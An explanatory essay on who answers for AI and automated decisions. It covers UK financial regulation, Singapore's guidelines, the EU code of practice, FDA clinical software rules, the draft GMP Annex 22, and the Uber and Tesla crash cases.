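Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm makes particular executives responsible for its key business areas. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how these firms treat customers and markets, must approve these executives, and a formal statement sets out each one's responsibilities. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) explains that a senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in her area. A faulty model is therefore not enough to prove that she did wrong, and the FCA must also look at what she did about the risk.

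The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the regime does not assign responsibility for AI to a particular senior manager, so each firm has to decide who is responsible. At the bank in the roof-loan case, the head of lending might assume that the technology chief is responsible for the scoring software, while the technology chief assumes that the head of lending is. A good statement of responsibilities would settle this before anything went wrong, for example by making the head of lending responsible for the software's decisions and the technology chief responsible for keeping it running.

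Sheldon Mills led the review for the FCA's board and published it in July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions. He sees a particular advantage in personal accountability. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat regulatory fines as a cost of growing quickly, and the regime could discourage this by also holding individuals accountable. This is plausible, since a bank can absorb a fine more easily than an executive can accept losing her career, but the review does not measure the effect.

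Mills sorts uses of AI by the role left for the person. The table applies his five roles to a loan.

| Person's role | How the bank might decide a loan | How well Mills thinks the regime works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk uses AI to summarise the file | Effectively |
| Collaborator | The clerk and the AI system work through the file together | Effectively |
| Consultant | The AI system recommends a result and the clerk decides | Effectively, though people may need to challenge the output |
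| Approver | The AI system prepares the refusal and the clerk authorises it | Accountability stays clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI system decides within limits and staff monitor it | Firms will probably struggle to show meaningful human control |

The assessment of the third role looks generous, since people in that role often accepted bad advice in the experiments. The difference between "Consultant" and "Approver" may exist only in the bank's procedures. Figures on how often staff overrule the software would help an executive tell which role they actually have.

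Firms that responded to the review wanted to know how to comply with the accountability model, and none wanted it changed. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can show that they took reasonable steps. He also wants firms to have better evidence that they are in control. They should test systems after launch as well as before, detect when a system moves outside its expected limits, and show that somebody responded. The FCA's board and executives will decide which recommendations to adopt.

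### How much would be enough?

The FCA published its own findings, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026. The report gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. In a media release in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, Wraight (2026) summarises the problems as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with firms adopting AI faster than they learn to govern it. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warning that supervision and enforcement may follow, after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms.

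Managers and their advisers had been asking for clearer rules all year. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that legal experts called on the FCA in January to close gaps that could leave senior managers personally exposed when AI fails. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance expected from senior managers. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained on 18 November that the October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

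Six days later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for AI agents in financial services. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so the FCA at least recognises that a bank executive does not control the whole chain.

The complaint is partly fair. An executive cannot tell in advance whether testing a language model on 200 old loan files would count as a reasonable step, or whether she needs 2,000. If the answer comes only through enforcement, other executives will learn it from the first one to be penalized. However, lawyers who advise such executives have an interest in certainty, and a fixed list of steps would have the same weakness as other checklists.

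Worked cases would be more useful than a list or a general principle. The FCA could describe a real deployment, including the tests the firm ran, the problems it found and the date the responsible executive restricted or stopped the system. It could then explain why it considered those steps adequate. Examples of good practice are similar, but they help an executive much less if she cannot tell whether the FCA would also have accepted a weaker effort.

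### Doubts about the human in the loop

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

The experiments on reviewers support this doubt, especially where a model is accurate and its errors are rare. Accountability also does not catch errors by itself, but it gives an executive a reason to fund measures that do, such as validators, rechecks of sampled files and alarms for unusual refusal rates. If she funds none of them, the bank has replaced a weak check with only a named person to hold responsible.

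Personal accountability can even produce more token reviews. An executive who fears for her position may want 50 clerks to sign off the software's decisions because that would look like a reasonable step. The FCA could discourage this by giving credit for sign-offs only if the firm can show that its reviewers catch errors and leave correct results alone. Executives would then have no reason to spend money on reviews that don't work, and clerks would be less likely to end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

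A bank can also assign only some of its oversight to senior managers. Data protection law still gives the roof-loan applicant the right to have a person reconsider an automated refusal. An executive responsible for 100,000 loan decisions a year can correct the scoring rule, but she will not read his bank statements. He needs an employee with the time and authority to do that, and the bank needs to pass what that employee learns to the people responsible for the model. A dozen successful challenges over repaid debts would strongly suggest a problem with the data.

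### Singapore includes every kind of AI

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has been less hesitant than the American agencies about new technology. On 7 October 2026 it issued final guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability for overseeing AI risks, controls throughout a system's life, management of AI from third parties, and effort in proportion to the risk.

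Firms have until 7 October 2027 to prepare for the duties on oversight and risk management systems, and another year for those on controls throughout a system's life and on the firm's capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. This order is sensible because a bank has to decide who answers for its AI systems and find out which ones it is running before anyone can test each system properly.

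In its November 2025 consultation draft, Singapore's central bank expected boards and senior management to maintain effective oversight of AI risks, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The central bank plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on AI agents would help, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Singapore and the United States have both left detailed advice on agents for later, but in Singapore the general guidelines will cover banks' agents in the meantime.

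Under the guidelines, a financial institution will also be accountable for the AI it uses in its services when another company developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This is clearly right for the customer, who dealt with the bank and may not know that the supplier exists. Whether it is right for the executive who has to answer for the AI depends on what she can find out about it and change.

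### Four jobs inside an AI company

The supplier may have named managers of its own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and their "systemic risks". Here the phrase means risks of large-scale harm to society, for example if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, whereas bankers use it for threats to the financial system.

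Commitment 8 of the code covers who inside the company is responsible for managing those risks. A developer has to define and allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines in detail. The code uses terms from ordinary risk management, where they usually mean something like this:

- *Risk oversight.* A committee of the board questions the executives about the company's risks and can demand changes.
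- *Risk ownership.* The executive in charge of a model manages the risks that come with it.
- *Risk support and monitoring.* A specialist team helps the owner to assess the risks and tracks whether the owner is dealing with them.
- *Risk assurance.* Internal auditors or outside assessors check whether the whole process works and report to the board.

When several people share oversight, no one person has to both promote a product and question its safety. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March, and in February its testers find that the model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks. The risk owner may also be the person who promised the release date. But the monitoring team can warn her that the safeguards are unfinished, an auditor can report it if she cut the tests short, and the board committee can postpone the release.

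This is close to the American separation of owner, validator and board, except that it splits the validator's job into continuous monitoring and a separate check on the whole process. It has the same weakness, because if the monitoring team reports to the executive who wants to release the model, that executive may in effect decide alone despite the four separate roles. The company's safety and security framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks, must describe this division of responsibility, so a regulator can at least see who was supposed to object.

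Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people in these roles appropriate staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power could matter a great deal, because a risk team without enough of it cannot test a large model thoroughly before release. The AI Act's requirement of "necessary support" for the overseers of high-risk systems is vaguer. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture, in which these people take a reasoned and balanced approach. That is a good aim, but a breach would be hard to prove.

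The Commission published its report on 28 October 2026. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarifying. It interprets them through their wording, the surrounding law and their purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. A developer can learn from this kind of analysis what it has promised to do, but not whether companies with four named roles release safer models.

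### Control over a bought-in model, or only blame

Suppose the head of lending buys an AI assistant, built on another company's language model, that reads loan applications and recommends whether to approve them. She never sees the training data and cannot change the model, and the supplier may update it without asking her. If the assistant starts recommending refusals because of debts that applicants have repaid, the FCA will still question her.

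She still chose the product, and she decides which loans it handles and how much its recommendation counts. She can also test it from outside. For example, her staff could keep 1,000 old applications with known correct answers and run them through the assistant after every update. If 30 recommendations change, someone can read those 30 files the same day, and she can suspend the assistant if the changes are bad. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the staff should run each one several times to learn how much variation is normal.

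American supervisors recommend much the same for conventional models. They accept that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still advise banks to understand how a purchased model works, validate it, and compare its results with real outcomes. A bank that finds a consistent error can also adjust the model's output, for example by having an employee check the records behind every refusal based on an old debt.

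The head of lending comes much closer than the clerk to meeting Matthias's conditions for fair responsibility, which included knowledge and suitable alternatives. She has a budget for testing and can refuse the supplier. But her knowledge is still incomplete, and her alternatives may be poor. Firms told the Mills Review that they depend on a core group of American models and a handful of large cloud companies. If every bank uses the same few models, switching suppliers may mean buying a product with similar faults.

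A single bank may also be unable to detect some faults. Mills warns that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see only a signal too weak to prompt action. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses one extra applicant in 500. A bank that handles 1,000 applications a month would expect two more wrong refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. Across 50 such banks, there would be 100 more each month. A regulator that collects figures from all of them could find the pattern, so Mills is right to want the FCA to monitor the whole market.

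Mills nevertheless writes that firms and individuals remain accountable even where parts of a model's behaviour are "outside their direct control". This is fair if accountability means that a manager must explain what she did with the control she had. It would be unfair to discipline her for an error that no reasonable test at her bank could have found. That would make her a moral crumple zone, even if she is well paid. The "reasonable steps" standard can allow for this, provided that the FCA judges her steps by what she could have known at the time.

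The law could also place more of the duty on suppliers. The British Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system. Regulators then directly supervise the services it provides to that system. The Treasury Committee wanted this for the major AI and cloud companies, but the Treasury had designated none when Addleshaw Goddard described the regime. Because the regime is meant to keep services running, designation would help more with an outage that stopped every bank from lending than with a problem with one man's loan for a roof.

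Commitment 8 has the same gap. The language model's developer may have a risk owner, a monitoring team, auditors and a board committee for the risk that its model helps cause a catastrophe. An ordinary wrong refusal is not a systemic risk in that sense, so the code does not require the developer to name anyone who answers for it. Even if the bank and the developer each have an excellent chart of responsibilities, the head of lending may not be able to find out from either one whom to call about repaid debts.

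The executive can close part of this gap with a contract that gives her a named contact at the supplier, notice before each update and the right to keep the old version while her staff test the new one. A small bank may not get these terms, in which case it should record what it asked for, what the supplier refused and what the executive did next. A regulator can recognise her response as reasonable if she limited the assistant to summarising files, but can fairly hold her responsible if she let it decide every loan anyway.

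## Medicine: the clinician's judgement and the drug factory's records

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that a person can control an AI system by checking each output. American law on medical software relies more on such checks. It exempts some programs that advise doctors from regulation as medical devices because a doctor can check the basis of their advice. By contrast, rules proposed by European regulators would require a drug factory to monitor a worker's performance and keep records of the checks if it relies on that worker to check a lightly tested AI model.

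### Four conditions for an exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed certain software from the definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

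- Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
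- Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

The FDA's current guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding. The FDA issued it on 29 January to make a minor correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced guidance from 2022.

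Whether software is exempt can depend on small differences in the data it uses. An exempt program may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and a program that analyses them is a device. Software that advises patients rather than professionals is also a device.

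The FDA normally expects exempt software to offer options rather than a single answer. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, such as a particular antibiotic, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it, provided the software meets the other conditions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider the January changes more than minor and find it unusual that the agency made them without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

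### The doctor in place of the regulator

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the software company state who should use the product and for which patients. The company should also list the inputs, explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and show the doctor what is missing or unusual in her patient's data.

One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The doctor sees how her patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline, and whether any expected data were missing from the record. If the software has misread the record, she can find the mistake. The FDA does not review this product before sale and relies instead on the doctor's ability to check its advice.

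This works well for the kidney software because the doctor understands the guideline and knows the patient, but it works less well for a statistical model. The FDA wants her to receive enough information about the data and the clinical studies to judge whether the model suits her patients. A regulator's specialist could demand more evidence and spend days on it, but a busy doctor has only the company's summary. She may spot one odd recommendation but, like the recruiter, will struggle to discover that the model underestimates risk in a whole group of patients.

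The exemption also depends on what the company designs and intends, not on what the doctor does, whereas data protection laws test whether the reviewer really contributed. The company could probably keep its exemption even if a hospital gave its doctors so little time that none of them ever opened the explanation. The company does not control the hospital's rota, and the hospital has no part in claiming the exemption.

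As a safeguard, the Act lets the US health secretary bring a software function back under the device rules, after giving notice and taking comments, if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But somebody must first recognise the danger in a product that no regulator has examined.

### Urgent decisions and opaque models

A doctor who has no time to review a model's advice, or cannot tell what it is based on, reviews it in name only. Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, accepts the principle of the exemption but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that "automation bias is real". It argues that the new guidance gives sophisticated software more room to operate without FDA oversight if the company presents it as support, avoids urgent, real-time uses and explains it well enough.

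The FDA keeps software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under the device rules. Such software fails the independent-review condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests can fall outside the device rules, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours cannot. The agency gives no general cut-off in hours, so companies have to judge the cases in between.

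Software can count as a device even when the doctor has time to review its recommendations, if the doctor lacks the information to do so. In another of the FDA's examples, a company has trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor has enough time and training, but the product is still a device because the company does not adequately disclose which information the software uses, whether the development and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Software that ranks treatments for depression is also a device, because the doctor cannot read the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

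This addresses much of the opacity problem, because a company that keeps its method secret loses the exemption. But a company can still qualify with a complex model if it discloses enough about it, and the FDA says only that developers may need "in some cases" to test whether users can review the advice. Time pressure is a bigger weakness. The agency's examples of exempt software assume that the doctor will have enough time, which depends on her employer. Physicians trained in AI missed many planted errors even in trials that used written cases, with no patient waiting.

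Industry has complained that the FDA is too strict. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it held back innovation and imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The statute's four conditions do not mention urgency, and doctors make urgent decisions every day. The FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. Better evidence would help, but the agency's reading does not depend on it, because a doctor with two minutes cannot review an explanation that takes ten minutes to read.

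### A sepsis alert at two in the morning

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours. Suppose a hospital's software searches ward patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts a doctor, who may overrule it. The FDA lists software like this as a device because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision, so the doctor's authority to overrule it does not qualify it for the exemption. TechTarget reported that the 2022 guidance also listed sepsis prediction software as a device. The company therefore has to meet the device rules, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval before sale.

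At two in the morning, the software flags a man who had bowel surgery two days earlier and now has a fever and a fast pulse. The doctor examines him, decides that this is a normal reaction to surgery, and dismisses the alert, though it won't be clear until later whether she was right.

Such decisions are hard to judge from the alerts alone. In a hypothetical month, the hospital has 1,000 ward patients, and 50 of them develop sepsis. The software flags 40 of those 50, along with 160 patients who do not have it. Doctors dismiss 150 of the 200 alerts.

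| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, doctor acts | 35 | 15 |
| Alert, doctor dismisses it | 5 | 145 |
| No alert | 10 | 790 |

The doctors dismiss three out of four of the software's alerts, and 97 per cent of those dismissals are correct. A manager who saw only the dismissal rate might tell them to follow the alerts more often, which would mostly mean treating people who are not ill. But the five wrong dismissals could be fatal, and the hospital can learn from them only by comparing the doctors' decisions with what happened to the patients.

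The ten patients without an alert are even easier to overlook, because a log of alerts would not include them. The hospital should therefore start with everyone who turned out to have sepsis, then check what the software and the doctor did in each case.

### Which models a drug factory may use

Drug factories in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), detailed rules for making medicines to a consistent quality. A proposed addition on AI, Annex 22, was open for consultation from 7 July to 7 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates.

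PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers machine learning models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A factory may use such a model only if it is static (it does not learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). These limits exclude large language models and other generative AI from critical work. For non-critical work, staff may use generative AI if qualified people take responsibility for checking that its outputs suit their purpose.

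A frozen model can still be wrong, but it makes the same mistake each time it gets the same input, so a test can find it before patients are at risk. Freezing the model removes Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning while in use.

The EU has not adopted Annex 22, and no revised text has replaced the consultation draft. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and in February expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. By June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI.

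The ban on generative AI may be dropped. Industry associations want a risk-based framework that would allow language models in critical work. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its impact and the available safeguards instead of by its type (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). For a workshop that began on 30 June, EMA asked experts how much human oversight a factory would still need after installing automatic guardrails, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough (EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop page). If the ban is dropped, more will depend on the people checking the outputs, since a model that passed a test might answer differently next time.

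Existing rules already require factories to control their AI. Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation* that Cuddy made this point at a conference in April, where an FDA official mentioned a recent warning letter that cited inappropriate use of AI. The lesson drawn from the letter was that people must be able to intervene and must keep ultimate responsibility.

### Sorting vials with a camera

Suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug. Workers currently hold each vial up to the light and look for cracks and specks of glass. The factory wants a camera with a frozen image model to sort the vials, and an operator to confirm the result.

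Under the draft, an expert in the process must first describe the model's task, including rare kinds of defect, and approve the results the model must achieve. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory must measure how well its workers do now. The table gives invented results for 200 defective vials.

| Defect | Defective vials | Workers find | Camera finds |
|---|---|---|---|
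| Cracks | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Glass particles | 100 | 80 | 74 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 172 |

The camera does slightly better than the workers overall but worse on glass particles, which could end up in a patient's bloodstream. The draft requires factories to test subgroups, such as types of defect, and allows a different pass mark for each. It does not explicitly require the model to match the workers in every subgroup. The final version should, because otherwise this camera could pass. The factory also has to test the camera on good vials, since a camera that rejected every vial would find every defect.

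The final test should use vials that were not in the model's training data. If the factory splits one pool of data into training and test sets, the developers must never have had access to the test set. During testing, the system records what influenced each result, for example with a heat map that shows whether it was the crack or a reflection beside it. The system also logs the model's confidence in each result. If confidence is very low, the factory should consider having the model mark the vial "undecided" instead of classifying it.

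The factory must keep the test documents, the test data, the records of who had access to them and, where relevant, the vials themselves. An inspector who doubts the results could ask the factory to run the same vials past the camera again. These duties apply even if the factory bought the model from a supplier. This is reasonable because the factory controls the production line and can collect defective vials, but it needs a contract that gives it the supplier's documents.

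### Testing the operator

Europe's draft Annex 22 lets a factory test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the decision. The factory must then write down the operator's responsibility, monitor her training and the consistency of her work "like any other manual process", and keep records. She may have to check every output, depending on the risk and how thoroughly the model was tested. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade. In his experience, most teams know much more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

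Without the monitoring, it would be a bad trade, because a weak reviewer cannot make up for a poorly tested model. The factory can measure how many defects its operator catches by adding secretly marked defective vials to the line. This is easier than planting errors in an aid office's live queue, but the factory must be certain that it recovers every marked vial before shipping.

The factory must monitor the operator's performance only if it has cut back on testing the model. If it tests the model fully and still has an operator confirm each result, these clauses place no express duty on it to find out whether the confirmation adds anything. It might therefore count the operator as a safeguard without any evidence.

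The factory also has to watch for changes in the model's performance and inputs. For example, a lamp may dim, or a new supplier's glass may reflect light differently. If the factory changes supplier, it must consider whether to retest the model, and it must justify any decision not to retest it.

Bhandari describes a case in which an operator's checks would not have been enough. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of incidents in its factories. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them, and rated every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the quality staff who approved it. The company found the error only when it compared several months of ratings by site. It now requires a formal assessment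 before using the tool at a site where it has not been trained.

### Who prevails in a disagreement

When a doctor disagrees with exempt software, her decision prevails, because the exemption assumes that she relies mainly on her own judgement. The FDA's guidance does not recommend recording the disagreement, so the software company may never learn that doctors keep rejecting a particular recommendation. The doctor can also overrule the sepsis alert, although that software is a device. The guidance does not cover the other rules for devices or how a hospital should follow up her decision.

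Annex 22 does not specify whether the operator's or the camera's decision prevails, so the factory has to settle this in its own procedure. Suppose the camera rejects a vial because of a speck, and the operator thinks the speck is an air bubble. A sensible procedure would let her reject any vial that the camera accepted, but not release one that it rejected. The disputed vial would go to a second inspector who did not know either decision. The factory would throw away some good vials, but that is much less harmful than injecting someone with glass.

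A hospital cannot copy this rule, because both kinds of mistake can harm the patient. If the doctor had to obey every alert, she would give strong antibiotics to many people who did not need them. She could ask a colleague for a second opinion, but a patient with sepsis gets worse during the wait, whereas a doubtful vial can sit in a tray until the second inspector arrives.

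## Driving: dividing blame between driver and manufacturer

A car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers 66 feet every second, so a person who has to correct its software may have only two or three seconds to notice a mistake and act. The car's records often show what the software and the person each did in that time, which lets prosecutors and juries examine the division of responsibility unusually closely.

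Engineers grade automated cars by how much they leave to the driver. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives by itself but may prompt the driver to take over. A Level 4 car does not need anyone to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped route.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was on a test route. Uber hoped to reach Level 4, but the car still had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel in case the software failed. The NTSB, the US federal board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

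| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
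| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

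Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took control, but it did not alert her that it was waiting. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for the whole 1.2 seconds would have reduced the car's speed to about 24 mph, ignoring the time brakes need to build up force.

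Vasquez could have prevented the crash. Streetlights lit the road, nothing blocked her view, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. But she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had responded to an alarm about 19 minutes earlier, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging, but in the crash the alarm sounded only a fifth of a second before impact.

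### What Uber had taken away

The car had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but an independent track test in Britain also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on, so the two systems could have worked together.

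Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road and the other recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. They usually checked after a report of a possible violation, and in under a year they caught 18 drivers using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

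The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB said of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task".

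This makes the order of blame look questionable. If the job typically causes long spells of inattention, the company that designed it had more control over the risk than the person doing it. However, Vasquez's lapse went well beyond a wandering mind. Company rules prohibited phones, and on the previous lap she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

### One prosecution

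The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, to decide on charges. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She sent the case back and advised the prosecutors to have an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone. They also argued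 that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), but the only criminal conviction was Vasquez's. She fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because watching the road could by itself have saved Herzberg. But she had no control over the disabled automatic braking, the second in which the system gave no warning, or the lack of a second operator, and the criminal case held nobody responsible for those.

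### Autopilot on Card Sound Road

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the blame, as one in Florida did for a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) lists Autopilot's features on the 2019 Model S as collision warnings, help with staying in the centre of the lane, and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. The car monitored the driver by detecting his hands on the wheel, and he could override the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

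On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road in Key Largo when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for it and drove through a stop sign and an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked off the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. They argued that the company should have:

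- prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a restriction known as geofencing
- checked drivers' attention with a camera, because hands on the wheel prove little about where someone is looking
- made the car brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane

They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers. Tesla's marketing came up before the trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video, later revealed to be staged, with a message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons."

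Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, he had not read the warnings, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that punishing a company for adding safety features would discourage others from adding them. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for objects outside the lane is also risky, because the vehicle behind may hit a car that stops for a hazard that isn't there.

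Tesla's argument is convincing on braking. A driver who presses the accelerator wants the car to go, and a car that often overrode the driver would be dangerous too. The argument is weaker on attention, because a camera might have warned McGee before he reached the stop sign. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, four months before this crash, its cars had cameras that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. This shows that a company could detect inattention while the car was moving, but it does not prove that Tesla could have sold such a system at the time, because Uber had a small test fleet and supervisors who reviewed the recordings.

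### From $129 million to Tesla's share

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* reports that McGee had already settled and was not part of the trial.

The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives the figure for Benavides Leon's parents as $59 million.

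| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total compensation | $70m + $59m | $129m |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129m | $86.43m |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Separate award | $200m |
| Tesla's total | $42.57m + $200m | $242.57m |

Punitive damages punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, so the jury's percentages did not reduce them. They make up 82 per cent of what Tesla owes. Reported totals vary because some reports add the $200 million in punitive damages to the full $129 million in compensatory damages. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* page, for example, refers to a $329 million verdict, while Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) counts only what Tesla owes.

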